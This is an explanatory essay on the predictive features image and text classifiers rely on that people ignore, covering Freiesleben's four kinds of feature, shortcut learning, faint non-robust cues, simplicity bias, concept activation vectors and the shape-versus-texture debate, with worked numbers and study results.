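# Predictive features that neural networks use and people do not

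## What is the claim, and what are the four kinds of feature?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Instead of writing out rules for it to follow, engineers give it examples, compare its outputs with the correct answers, and adjust the weights until errors become rare. Networks built this way recognise objects in photographs, read medical scans, play board games and produce text, often using properties of the data that a person would not have picked. Someone telling a sweater from a shoe would probably mention the sleeves, but a network might use the pattern of the knit, or the colour of the paper behind the object in the shop's photograph.

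The philosopher Timo Freiesleben sorted such properties into four kinds while questioning engineers' common belief that networks must learn human concepts to do complex tasks. He also speculated, in a single sentence, that the useful concepts people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "feature", "concept" and "use" mean.

### What a trained classifier does

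A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives a probability for each possible label. If the only labels are sweater and shoe, the network needs to give only one number, the probability v that the picture shows a shoe. During training, a formula called the loss assigns a penalty to each output. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which equals log(1/v) if the picture shows a shoe and log(1/(1−v)) if it shows a sweater. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

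No predictor has a lower expected penalty than one that gives the true probability of the label given the input. Suppose that 80% of all photographs with a certain look show shoes. A network that answers 0.8 for every one of them has an average penalty of 0.50 (with natural logarithms). If it answers 0.5, the average is 0.69, and if it answers 0.99, the average is 0.93, because the penalty is so large for the photographs that don't show shoes. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call losses with this property "proper" in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*.

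Real networks only approximate that ideal. A network of fixed size cannot represent every function, and training ends at weights that are hard to improve by small steps. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured the gap on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. The confidence of ConvNeXt, one of the newer image networks they tested, differed from its actual rate of correct answers by about 9 percentage points on average, mostly because its confidence was too low. The difference was about 4 points for the older Vision Transformer, although ConvNeXt was more accurate (86.2% against 81.8%).

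The loss depends only on the network's final number and the correct label, not on how the network reached that number. If one network outputs 0.8 for an image because of the object's outline and another outputs 0.8 because of the background, both have the same loss.

### Features and concepts

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that assigns a real number to each input. How furry an image looks is a feature. So is the brightness of its bottom left corner, and so is any weighted sum of pixels, whether or not anyone has a word for it. To say when a feature helps, they code the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1, rescale the feature f so that it has mean zero and variance one, and call it useful if, for some ρ above zero,

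$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho .$$

High values of a useful feature tend to go with one label and low values with the other. (If the correlation is negative, −f is the useful feature.) The inputs come from a distribution 𝒟, so a feature is useful only for a particular population of inputs.

A concept has to do more than a feature. On Freiesleben's account, it must sort things, and the sorting must be useful in a task. Someone with the concept of a sweater can pick sweaters out of a pile, and can also use that ability to pack for Norway. Freiesleben applies both requirements to networks. An internal unit represents the concept of shoelaces only if it becomes active whenever shoelaces are in the picture and removing it damages the predictions that depend on laces.

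Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. Even a distinction that only a handful of textile conservators draw qualifies.

### Sweaters and shoes

Freiesleben imagines a network that separates sweaters from shoes and asks what it could be going by.

The network could recognise a shoe by its shape, which is a definitional feature because it is part of what makes a thing a shoe. An experimenter can test for this by cutting each picture into square tiles and shuffling them. This destroys the outlines but preserves colours and surface textures, so if accuracy collapses, the network needed the outline.

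A network that scores pictures for "shoe" could rely on laces, or on the pleats of a sweater. Slip-on shoes have no laces, but laces are good evidence of a shoe and people treat them as such, which makes them a familiar cue. To test whether the network relies on laces, one can edit them out, leave everything else alone, and see whether the "shoe" score drops, or paint laces onto a sweater and see whether it rises. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model to run this kind of test. The language model guesses at an attribute, generates or edits pictures with and without that attribute, compares the scores, and revises the guess if the scores do not differ. The researchers found that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds, and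 that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

Freiesleben's example of an unfamiliar cue is the texture typical of sweaters. Researchers can test whether a network uses it by smoothing the picture with a filter that blurs fine surface detail but keeps edges, or by digitally replacing the sweater's texture with leather. If the network's score drops, that shows only that it used the texture. To call the cue unfamiliar, researchers also have to show people the smoothed pictures and find that the change barely affects their ability to recognize the sweater.

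The last kind is the spurious feature, which predicts the class in one data set but not in others. For example, the photographer may have shot the shoes on grey paper. Swapping the backdrops shows whether a network relies on the backdrop. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case, a network that appears to classify cows well but fails when a cow is pictured on a beach instead of the usual grass.

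Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) ran several of these tests on both people and networks in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, altered them in four ways, and showed them to twenty people for a fifth of a second each. No participant saw two versions of the same picture. The numbers below are the share of original accuracy that remained after each change. ResNet50 is a standard image network, and the version used here had only basic training.

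| | Shuffled, 3×3 tiles (overall shape) | Shuffled, 6×6 tiles (shape of parts) | Surface smoothed (texture) | Greyscale (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

People lose about 2% of their accuracy when texture is removed, while ResNet50 loses about a fifth. So ResNet50 uses some fine surface detail that people can do without, much as in Freiesleben's example. But it depends far more on the shape of local parts, so Burgert and colleagues reject an influential earlier conclusion that networks of this type are inherently biased towards texture. CLIP's results are close to the human row throughout, which suggests that the way a network is trained affects how far its cues differ from ours. However, a network could match people on these four coarse categories and still use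 quite different details within each.

These tests are imprecise. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds block edges that might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Editing a picture can show that a network relies on a feature, but even better editing would not show which of Freiesleben's kinds the feature belongs to. That depends on facts outside the network: what the word "shoe" means, what people do with the same pictures, and how well the feature predicts on other pictures. These facts are separate, so they can combine in ways his list does not cover. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, so grass behind a cow may be a cue that people use, even though it fails when the cow is on a beach.

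### Where an unfamiliar cue becomes a spurious one

The knit and the grey paper can have the same usefulness by the formula above, even though the first looks like a clear case of an unfamiliar cue and the second like a clear case of a spurious feature. Suppose a shop's catalogue contains equal numbers of sweaters and shoes. 90% of the sweaters and 10% of the shoes have a knitted surface, while 10% of the sweaters and 90% of the shoes have grey paper behind them. Each feature then has a usefulness of 0.8, and tests on more pictures from this catalogue give no reason to prefer one to the other.

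In a second shop, which uses backdrops at random, the usefulness of the grey paper drops to zero and that of the knit stays at 0.8, as Freiesleben's labels would lead one to expect. But in a third shop, which specialises in running shoes, 60% of the shoes have knitted uppers, and the usefulness of the knit is only about 0.35. In a shop where shoes were knitted as often as sweaters, it would be zero, and the knit would be as spurious as the paper. Freiesleben himself lists "fabrics" among the spurious features and sweater texture among the reliable cues, though the two are similar.

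Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve this task by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. They sort decision rules by the data they work on: some work only on the training examples, "shortcuts" also work on similar data, and the intended rule also works on data that differ systematically. They concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder." The main advantage of Freiesleben's scheme is that it has a place for rules that nobody intended but that still work on systematically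 different data, while theirs has no obvious place for them.

Researchers use the word "spurious" loosely, as Bell and Wang (2024) found when they read 287 papers on the subject for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. Only 12 of the papers used the word in that sense. 126 objected to correlations that fail on new data, 104 to correlations irrelevant to the task, 80 to harmful ones, and 53 to correlations that a person would not use. Some papers did more than one of these. By the last standard, every unfamiliar cue is spurious by definition, and Freiesleben's distinction disappears.

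The statistical standard does not fit Freiesleben's distinction either. In an example from Bell and Wang, tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, but moonlight can still predict tides for as long as there is a moon. Freiesleben's sense of "spurious" is closest to that of the 126 papers concerned with new data. Bell and Wang find that such papers rarely specify which new data they mean, and the same correlation can count as spurious or not depending on whether the test pictures come from another city or another continent. Requiring a correlation to hold under every possible distribution would not solve this problem, because no correlation does.

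So the description "unfamiliar but reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. The distinction still isn't arbitrary, because whether the knit predicts sweaters in a given set of inputs is a matter of fact.

### The speculation about numbers

Freiesleben argues for a weaker claim, that networks may use features of all four kinds. He starts with transfer learning, the reuse of parts of a trained network on a new task, which would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of one data set. He then cites experiments in which adding or subtracting a human concept inside a network changed its predictions. Finally, he takes adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool networks but not people, as a sign that networks also rely on cues people do not use.

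Freiesleben then speculates that, from a purely predictive point of view, there are "probably many more useful concepts humans do not use" than concepts they do use. He gives no argument for this, and the evidence for the weaker claim does not supply one. A single unfamiliar cue in one network would be enough to show that such cues exist, but it would be almost no evidence of how many there are.

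The speculation is also about concepts, whereas the four kinds are kinds of feature. Every function of the pixels is a feature, so there are infinitely many, and almost all lack names. If "concept" meant only "useful feature", the speculation would be true but not very interesting. It is substantive only if a concept is a way of sorting things that is reusable and serves some purpose, and such concepts are much harder to count.

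### What "people do not use it" can mean

People can see the knit of a sweater. Freiesleben suggests that they ignore it because other features predict better and are easier to make out from a distance. This explanation doesn't imply that they are unable to use it. Knitters have names for ribbing and cable stitch, so these are human concepts by his own definition, even though people don't habitually use them to tell sweaters from shoes. His leading example therefore supports the existence of concepts that people leave unused in a particular task, but not of concepts that nobody has.

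People might be unable to perceive other features, such as a pattern of tiny brightness changes across a whole photograph. There might also be features that people could not grasp even if someone displayed them clearly. Buckner (2020) raises both possibilities in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. He suggests that people may fail to recognise some of the features networks use to make predictions because our eyesight is not sharp enough, or because our minds cannot take in patterns spread over the entire image.

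If people ignore a cue, that is only weak evidence that they cannot see it. One experiment in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) used pictures with a small disturbance near the border, covering 2% of the pixels, that made a network give the wrong label. People would not normally give the pictures that label, yet 87% of the participants identified the machine's answer more often than chance. They evidently picked up something in the disturbance that they normally had no reason to act on. A visible patch is an easy case, however, so this result does not show that people can see much fainter patterns.

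Even showing that people do not use a feature is hard. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that viewers under time pressure made more errors on pictures with disturbances designed to mislead networks, and that the disturbances could push their choices towards a chosen wrong class. The researchers used flipped versions of the same disturbances as a control and concluded that the disturbances did more than add noise. If that is right, people are sometimes sensitive to cues they would never mention, so asking them what they go by is a poor way to find out what they use.

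People may also be able to understand features they cannot see. Many flowers, for example, have ultraviolet markings that are invisible to the naked eye but easy to describe in a photograph taken with an ultraviolet camera. Buckner mentions augmented-reality headsets as a possible way to make the features that networks detect visible to people. He also asks whether people would use such features in their own classifications if they could recognise them. They might not, since hardly anyone uses the knit of a sweater for classification, even though everyone can see it.

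The reverse combination is also possible. A feature could be a weighted sum of the brightness at ten thousand points in a picture. Each point is easy to see, and a printed list of the weights would specify the feature completely, but nobody who read the list could look at a new picture and say whether the sum was high or low. "Could not grasp it" seems the right description for such a feature, but it is the hardest of these descriptions to support with evidence. An experimenter would have to display the feature, explain it, let people practise, and watch them fail. Even then, someone else might find a better explanation, or a simpler rule that approximates the sum closely enough to be useful.

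## Why would a network use cues that people ignore?

A person could not realistically classify images by computing a weighted sum of ten thousand brightness values, but a neural network computes weighted sums at every layer. The training loss does not offset this difference, because it includes no reward for using cues that people find natural. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, for a classifier, a tail or ears are no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

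The point is easiest to see in a simplified classifier that multiplies each feature f by a weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss that falls as this total agrees better with the label is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\cdot\Big(b+\sum_f w_f\,f(x)\Big)\Big]\;=\;-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,].$$

(The right-hand side assumes that the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, so the constant cancels.) The expectation on the right is the feature's usefulness, as defined earlier, and nothing else about the feature appears in the loss. For weights of a fixed overall size, the loss is lowest when each weight is proportional to its feature's usefulness. A feature with a usefulness of 0.1 still gets a ninth of the weight of a feature with a usefulness of 0.9.

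Cross-entropy handles overlapping cues better, since it doesn't count two copies of the same cue twice, but it also doesn't depend on whether anyone recognises the cues.

### Nine hundred faint cues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) use an artificial task to show how much a classifier can gain from cues that seem worthless individually. In a version with specific numbers, the label is +1 (shoe) or −1 (sweater) with equal probability. One familiar cue, say the presence of laces, matches the label 95% of the time. The other 900 cues are faint, and could be brightness values at 900 points. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for shoes and −0.1 for sweaters. For a given label, the faint cues are independent of one another.

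A single faint cue has the right sign 54% of the time. A person would need more than 600 labelled examples before the cue's accuracy was two standard errors above chance, and would have little reason to track it when the laces are easy to see. But when a classifier averages the cues, the mean stays at 0.1 while the independent errors partly cancel, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of cues. For all 900 cues, the standard deviation is 1/30, or about 0.033. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 0.13% of the time.

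| Faint cues in the average | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% |
| 25 | 69.1% |
| 100 | 84.1% |
| 271 | 95.0% |
| 900 | 99.9% |

Under the simplified loss, the familiar cue gets a weight of 0.9 and each faint cue a weight of about 0.1. The familiar cue then contributes 0.9 towards the correct label or away from it, while the faint cues together contribute about 9 towards it (900 × 0.1 × 0.1). So the classifier usually gives the right answer even when the familiar cue is wrong. The faint cues also do much better under cross-entropy, where the lowest average penalty a predictor can reach is about 0.004 with the faint cues alone and 0.20 with the familiar cue alone.

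This accuracy is fragile. If someone shifts every cue by 0.2 against the label, the mean of each faint cue moves from 0.1 to −0.1, and the accuracy of their average falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The shift is only a fifth of a standard deviation for any one faint cue, so no single value looks out of place, but it is six standard deviations for the average. The familiar cue keeps its sign and stays 95% accurate. Tsipras and colleagues call cues like the faint ones non-robust. They prove that, in this task, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time under the worst such shift.

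The example shows that faint cues can outperform a familiar one, but this depends heavily on the faint cues being independent. If every pair of them had a correlation of just 0.01 for a given label, the average of all 900 would be right only 83% of the time, and adding more cues of the same kind would not raise that much above 84%. The classifier would then do better with the laces. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far more strongly correlated than that, so the example is little evidence of how often faint cues outperform familiar ones in practice.

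Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to inputs that were only weakly correlated with the label. As they let the classifier use more of these inputs, its accuracy on unaltered digits rose and its resistance to small changes fell. They add that when training data are limited, some of the weak correlations could be noise.

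### People can overlook the better cue

People could not be expected to average 900 faint cues by eye, but *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) tested whether they pick up the most predictive cue when it is easy to see. Each picture belonged to one of five invented categories and showed 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, grouped into five straight segments. Each category had its own arrangement of segments, which the researchers call its shape, and its own value of a second cue. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. In the most telling version, the second cue predicted the category in all of the training pictures, while the shape was present in only 80% of them and the rest had segments in random places.

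In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training pictures for a second each, guessed the category, and then learned the right answer. After each block of training, they classified new pictures without feedback, including some with no coherent shape, where only the fully reliable cue remained. In three of the four experiments, their mean accuracy on those pictures was between 18% and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so they had apparently learned nothing about the reliable cue. In the fourth, that cue was the colour of the whole figure, and 18 of the 25 participants relied on it.

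Malhotra and colleagues trained the image network ResNet50 on 2,000 pictures of the same kind. In all four experiments it relied almost exclusively on the fully reliable cue, and in most of them its accuracy was close to chance when only the shape remained. They then tried a version already trained on pictures designed to make it favour shape. It still relied on the more predictive cue, even when they froze every layer except the last.

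Poor eyesight doesn't explain the human results. In a pilot study, people could remember where a patch was and click on the same position in another picture, with a median error of a quarter of a patch's width. Competition from shape doesn't explain them either. In a follow-up, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape cue and gave ten people each of the other cues to learn. Accuracy was 99% for the colour of the whole figure and 52% for patch size, but only 21% for segment colour and 17% for the single patch. The network learned all four. Accuracy for segment colour and the single patch stayed at chance even when the researchers told new participants what to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered a larger bonus.

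Malhotra and colleagues attribute this difference to people's limited cognitive capacity. To learn the segment rule, for example, a person might have to hold five colours in memory, compare them with the colours in earlier pictures from the same category, and rule out those that don't recur. That may exceed the capacity of visual short-term memory, so people settle for a cue that takes less effort. A network has no such bottleneck, since every training picture can adjust all of its weights a little. In the preprint, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2021) suggested that the human preference might also be useful, because features that take people less effort to learn may generalise better to new objects.

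The comparison between people and the network is uneven. The network trained on its 2,000 pictures until the loss stopped falling, while people had 300 trials, after a lifetime in which shape had been a good guide to what things are. Malhotra and colleagues concede that with much more training, some participants might switch to the better cue, at least in cases like patch size. All of these cues are also easy to describe in a sentence, so people have the concepts but don't use them, as with the knit of a sweater.

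People and networks may also differ in how many cues they combine. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) describes a learner who sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple circle and a purple diamond both called "feps". Because diamonds can have either name, people typically conclude that shape is irrelevant and that a green circle is a dax. A learner that goes by overall resemblance has no clear answer, because a green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard networks rely more on resemblance, although earlier psychological research had found both kinds of generalisation in people. A system that generalises by resemblance will tend to keep using cues that a person would have discarded as irrelevant.

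### Training favours easy cues

Which cues a network uses seems to depend on more than how well they predict. In the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, the network relied on the second cue even when shape was equally reliable, whereas a statistical model with no built-in preferences learned both cues in every experiment.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied such preferences with inputs of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could extract. The other 16 carried a harder one, which depended on whether certain digits matched, so no single weighted sum could extract it. The researchers kept the hard feature matching the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one did. They trained a small network on 256 examples, then tested how much it relied on each feature by making the other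 uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time.

That result must come from how training gets from random weights to the final ones, because the loss can't explain it. The lowest average cross-entropy is 0.50 with the easy feature alone and 0.33 with the hard feature alone, and a network that used both would do better still.

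Networks may favour some cues because those cues are easier to recover from their layers even before training. Hermann and Lampinen used pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, and tested how well a simple linear readout could recover each property from the upper layers of an untrained, random network. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Sometimes the less favoured property even became harder to recover than it had been before training.

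Part of the reason is that cross-entropy training pushes a network less as its predictions improve. Each training example pushes on the network's output in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability the network gave the correct label. At the start, with an output near 0.5, the gap is 0.5. If the network soon reaches 0.99 on every picture by using colour, the gap shrinks to 0.01, and the pressure to learn anything about shape is fifty times weaker. Shape may be just as useful by the formula, but the network has little left to gain from it after learning colour.

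*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) introduced the term "availability" for how easily a network can extract and use a feature, as opposed to how well the feature predicts. In its experiments, the size, colour and fineness of detail of image backgrounds all affected how readily networks used the background as a shortcut. Visual prominence seems to matter too. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), networks had to separate low digits from high ones when 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high ones were green. The difference between red and green accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the raw pixels, and networks picked up features of this kind early in training. The usefulness formula does not show this effect, because it rescales every feature to the same variance before comparing them.

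An early advantage can also persist. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mathematical analysis mainly of simple linear networks, finds that shortcut features still contribute more to the output than other features after training has converged.

Features of text compete in a similar way. Suppose that all the computer code in a training set has Spanish wording and all the ordinary prose is in English. A language model trained to separate the two could learn to recognise either code or Spanish. When a small model trained this way is tested on English code and Spanish prose, it sorts them by language. Repeating this test with a few dozen properties of text gives each property a "strength", much like a chess rating, and the difference between two ratings is a good guide to which property the classifier will use. Properties present throughout a passage, such as its language,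 tend to be strong. Whether the passage is true is among the weakest, although people care about it a great deal. Retraining the whole model produces noticeably different rankings from training a simple readout of its internal activity.

Networks tend to learn easy features first, and *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) uses this tendency to improve training. The researchers briefly train a small model, treat the examples it learns early as the ones with easy features, and give a larger model extra copies or rewordings of the rest. The larger model then learns easy and difficult features at a more even pace.

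### When a perfect cue goes unused

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, went further by testing five weak but easy features against one perfect but difficult one. Each weak feature matched the label 60% of the time, so even a majority vote of all five would be right only 68% of the time. All six features were parities. To compute a parity, a network has to find a hidden subset of about half the digits in its input and determine whether that subset contains an odd or even number of ones. This is harder for longer strings of digits.

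Paren tested a multilayer perceptron and a transformer, the more complex design behind most language models. With 8,000 training examples, both networks fitted nearly all of their training data but struggled to learn the perfect feature once it was ten or more digits long, or fourteen or more when the weak features were only two digits long. They could fit the training examples without the perfect feature by memorising them, but this didn't help with new examples. Training on fresh examples at every step improved the perceptron's results but often made the transformer's worse.

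The 900 faint cues are easier to learn than parity because each cue is slightly useful on its own. Training can pick them up gradually, lowering the loss a little at each step. In a parity, no single digit helps predict the answer. Even someone who knows all but one of the relevant digits can only guess, because the last digit can always flip the answer. A network therefore can't improve gradually until it has found nearly the whole rule.

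Which features are easy to learn also depends on the kind of network. Across Paren's experiments, transformers coped better with noisy features and worse with complicated ones than perceptrons did. The transformers were about 35 times larger and had different training settings, so their design may not explain the whole difference. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) supports the general picture, tracing transformers' failures on some noisy logical tasks to their bias towards simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the inputs were pictures made of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a more complicated colour photograph, either of which could reveal the label. A standard network relied mostly on the digit, but the researchers could steer the network towards either tile by changing only the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its weighted sum.

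### More data makes complicated cues worthwhile

Many of these preferences for easy cues come from small data sets, and they can change as the data grow. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of describing the training labels in as few bits as possible. A predictor p has a fixed cost L(p), the number of bits needed to describe the predictor itself, and a running cost D(p), the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions require. For N examples, the total to minimise is

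$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a description using a simple cue takes a fixed 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, while one using a complicated cue takes a fixed 1,100 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. The complicated cue saves 0.4 bits per example, so it needs 2,500 examples to make up for the extra 1,000 bits. It gives the shorter description only when there are more examples than that.

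Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits, again training networks to tell low digits from high ones. In one set of experiments, colour was a simple but unreliable cue, and the digit's shape was more complicated but more reliable. In another, the picture also contained a small watermark that predicted the label very well in training but required the network to memorise many patterns. The researchers estimated each cue's complexity from how many examples a network needed to learn it alone, then calculated where networks should switch between cues. The predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with those observed in trained networks. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts sudden switches. The theory also assumes that each predictor uses a separate set of features, which is rarely true of natural images.

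If this carries over to larger networks, more data should lead them to use more complicated cues, including some that people would find too laborious to learn. But the extra cues may not be reliable. With more data, the networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in one experiment and from the shape to the watermark in the other, and the watermark would not help with pictures from a new source.

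People may prefer easy cues just as networks do. Geirhos and colleagues note that psychologists, teachers and linguists know of similar shortcuts, and they suggest that learning systems in general may take them. But people and networks differ in which cues are easy for them. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, the colour of a whole figure was easy for both the people and the network, while the colour of one segment was easy only for the network. Networks can also fail to learn a long parity even when it predicts perfectly, and most people presumably would too. Counting useful concepts by looking inside today's trained networks would therefore miss some, even if the list of features those networks use were complete.

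## How far do networks share human concepts?

Training neither rewards nor penalises human concepts. People recognise a shoe by its shape because shape is a reliable cue, and a cue that is reliable for people will often be reliable for a network trained on the same objects. We would therefore expect networks and people to use some of the same features. Researchers have found such overlap using several methods, though most of these are better at showing that it exists than at measuring its size.

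### Shapes, airplanes and reusable layers

When Burgert and colleagues broke up the shapes of objects' parts in the shuffled photographs described earlier, ResNet50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, which is direct evidence that image networks use definitional features. In a further experiment that left only one kind of information in each image, networks did best with shape, worse with texture, and nearly failed with colour. That ranking holds for everyday photographs, but networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial images more on texture. This would not surprise specialists, because colour matters in diagnosing skin conditions and fields seen from above are mostly texture.

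Networks can also pick up familiar cues that nobody labelled for them. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses a network whose task was to name scenes, such as airfields and hangars. Some of its units came to respond to airplanes, which are good evidence of a hangar.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single units represent human concepts. The researchers who reported such units compared the region where a unit was active with the region that people had marked as, for example, an airplane. They counted a match even if the overlap was only 4% of the two regions' combined area. Removing a unit made the network only about 8% worse, on average, at recognising a class. Few single units therefore meet his two requirements, which are to be active when the concept is present and to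 matter to the prediction. But his objection is about where networks store concepts, and a network could still spread a concept across many units.

Freiesleben's argument from transfer learning gives broader evidence that networks learn something reliable. An engineer typically takes a network trained on images such as ImageNet photographs, keeps most of its layers, replaces the last layer, and briefly trains the network on a new task. This often works well even with few new examples. If the old layers had learned only quirks like the grey paper in the shop's catalogue, they would help little, because the new pictures would lack those quirks or contain them without any link to the new labels.

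This argument shows that networks do not rely only on spurious features, but it shows little else. A network might need only a few good features to make transfer worthwhile. Two data sets can also share a quirk. If photographers usually put the main object in the centre, a feature that depends on this will transfer from one collection of photographs to another and still fail on security footage. And a feature that people do not use can still transfer, as the knit of a sweater would probably transfer to a catalogue of scarves.

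### Testing for a concept that someone supplies

Researchers can test whether a network has learned a particular human concept by looking for it in the network's activations. The best-known method is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. It can be used to test, for example, whether a network uses the colour red to recognise fire engines.

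The researchers collect examples of the concept, such as pictures of red things, along with random pictures. They run them through the trained network and record one layer's activations, a long list of numbers for each picture. Then they train a simple linear classifier to separate the lists for red pictures from the rest. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the space of possible activations, and the concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to it, pointing towards the red pictures.

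The last step is to test whether this direction matters to the prediction. The researchers take ordinary pictures of fire engines and calculate whether a slight shift of the activations along v would raise the "fire engine" score. If f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h is the function by which the later layers turn that list into the score, the effect of a very small shift is proportional to

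$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v .$$

The TCAV score is the share of fire-engine pictures for which S(x) is positive. Any direction will raise the network's fire-engine score for some pictures, so the researchers repeat the procedure with random pictures in place of the red ones and disregard a concept if its results are not clearly different from the random ones. According to Freiesleben, Kim and colleagues found that networks use colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that one network associated aprons with women.

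TCAV's main limit is that someone has to supply examples of each concept, so it can only test for concepts that people already have. If a layer contained one human concept and ninety-nine useful directions that nobody had noticed, TCAV could find the human concept but would not reveal the other directions. Even many successful tests therefore provide little evidence about what proportion of a network's concepts are human.

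The method can also misidentify what it finds. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures, the vector for "basketball" might stand for orange instead. More varied examples would help there, but Räz argues that a set of examples never fully determines a concept. The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an airplane. Räz adds that TCAV finds only what a linear classifier can separate, so it would miss a concept that the layer encodes in a more complicated way.

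### The cat with elephant skin

An influential experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and networks classify pictures when shape and texture disagree. Its 1,280 pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet50's. Three other networks ranged from 17% to 43%.

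Texture was apparently enough for the task these networks had learned. A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline, still had the right ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70% of the time. Texture is also easy to find, since far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*.

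Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet50 trained on the repainted pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. Its five best guesses included the right label for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, whereas the same network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted pictures. Both networks had the same design, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data.

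Later researchers have questioned the test itself. Burgert and colleagues object that the borrowed texture filled the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often could not tell what the textures were. Viewers' agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people may have answered by shape partly because it was the only cue they could make out. The networks usually recognised neither cue when they could choose from all thousand ImageNet classes instead of 16, naming the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%.

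Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time, but shuffling might damage a picture more than smoothing does, so a bigger loss of accuracy would not necessarily show a greater reliance on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with a fixed set of simple image statistics, measured how much an alteration reduced the differences between categories relative to the differences within them, and compared alterations that did equal damage by this measure. All five convolutional networks they tested (the family that includes ResNet50) then relied more on texture than on shape. This isn't conclusive, because other statistics might rank the damage differently, and the researchers distorted shapes by warping the pictures instead of shuffling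 them. But it means the original finding about these older networks may have been right even though the original pictures were flawed.

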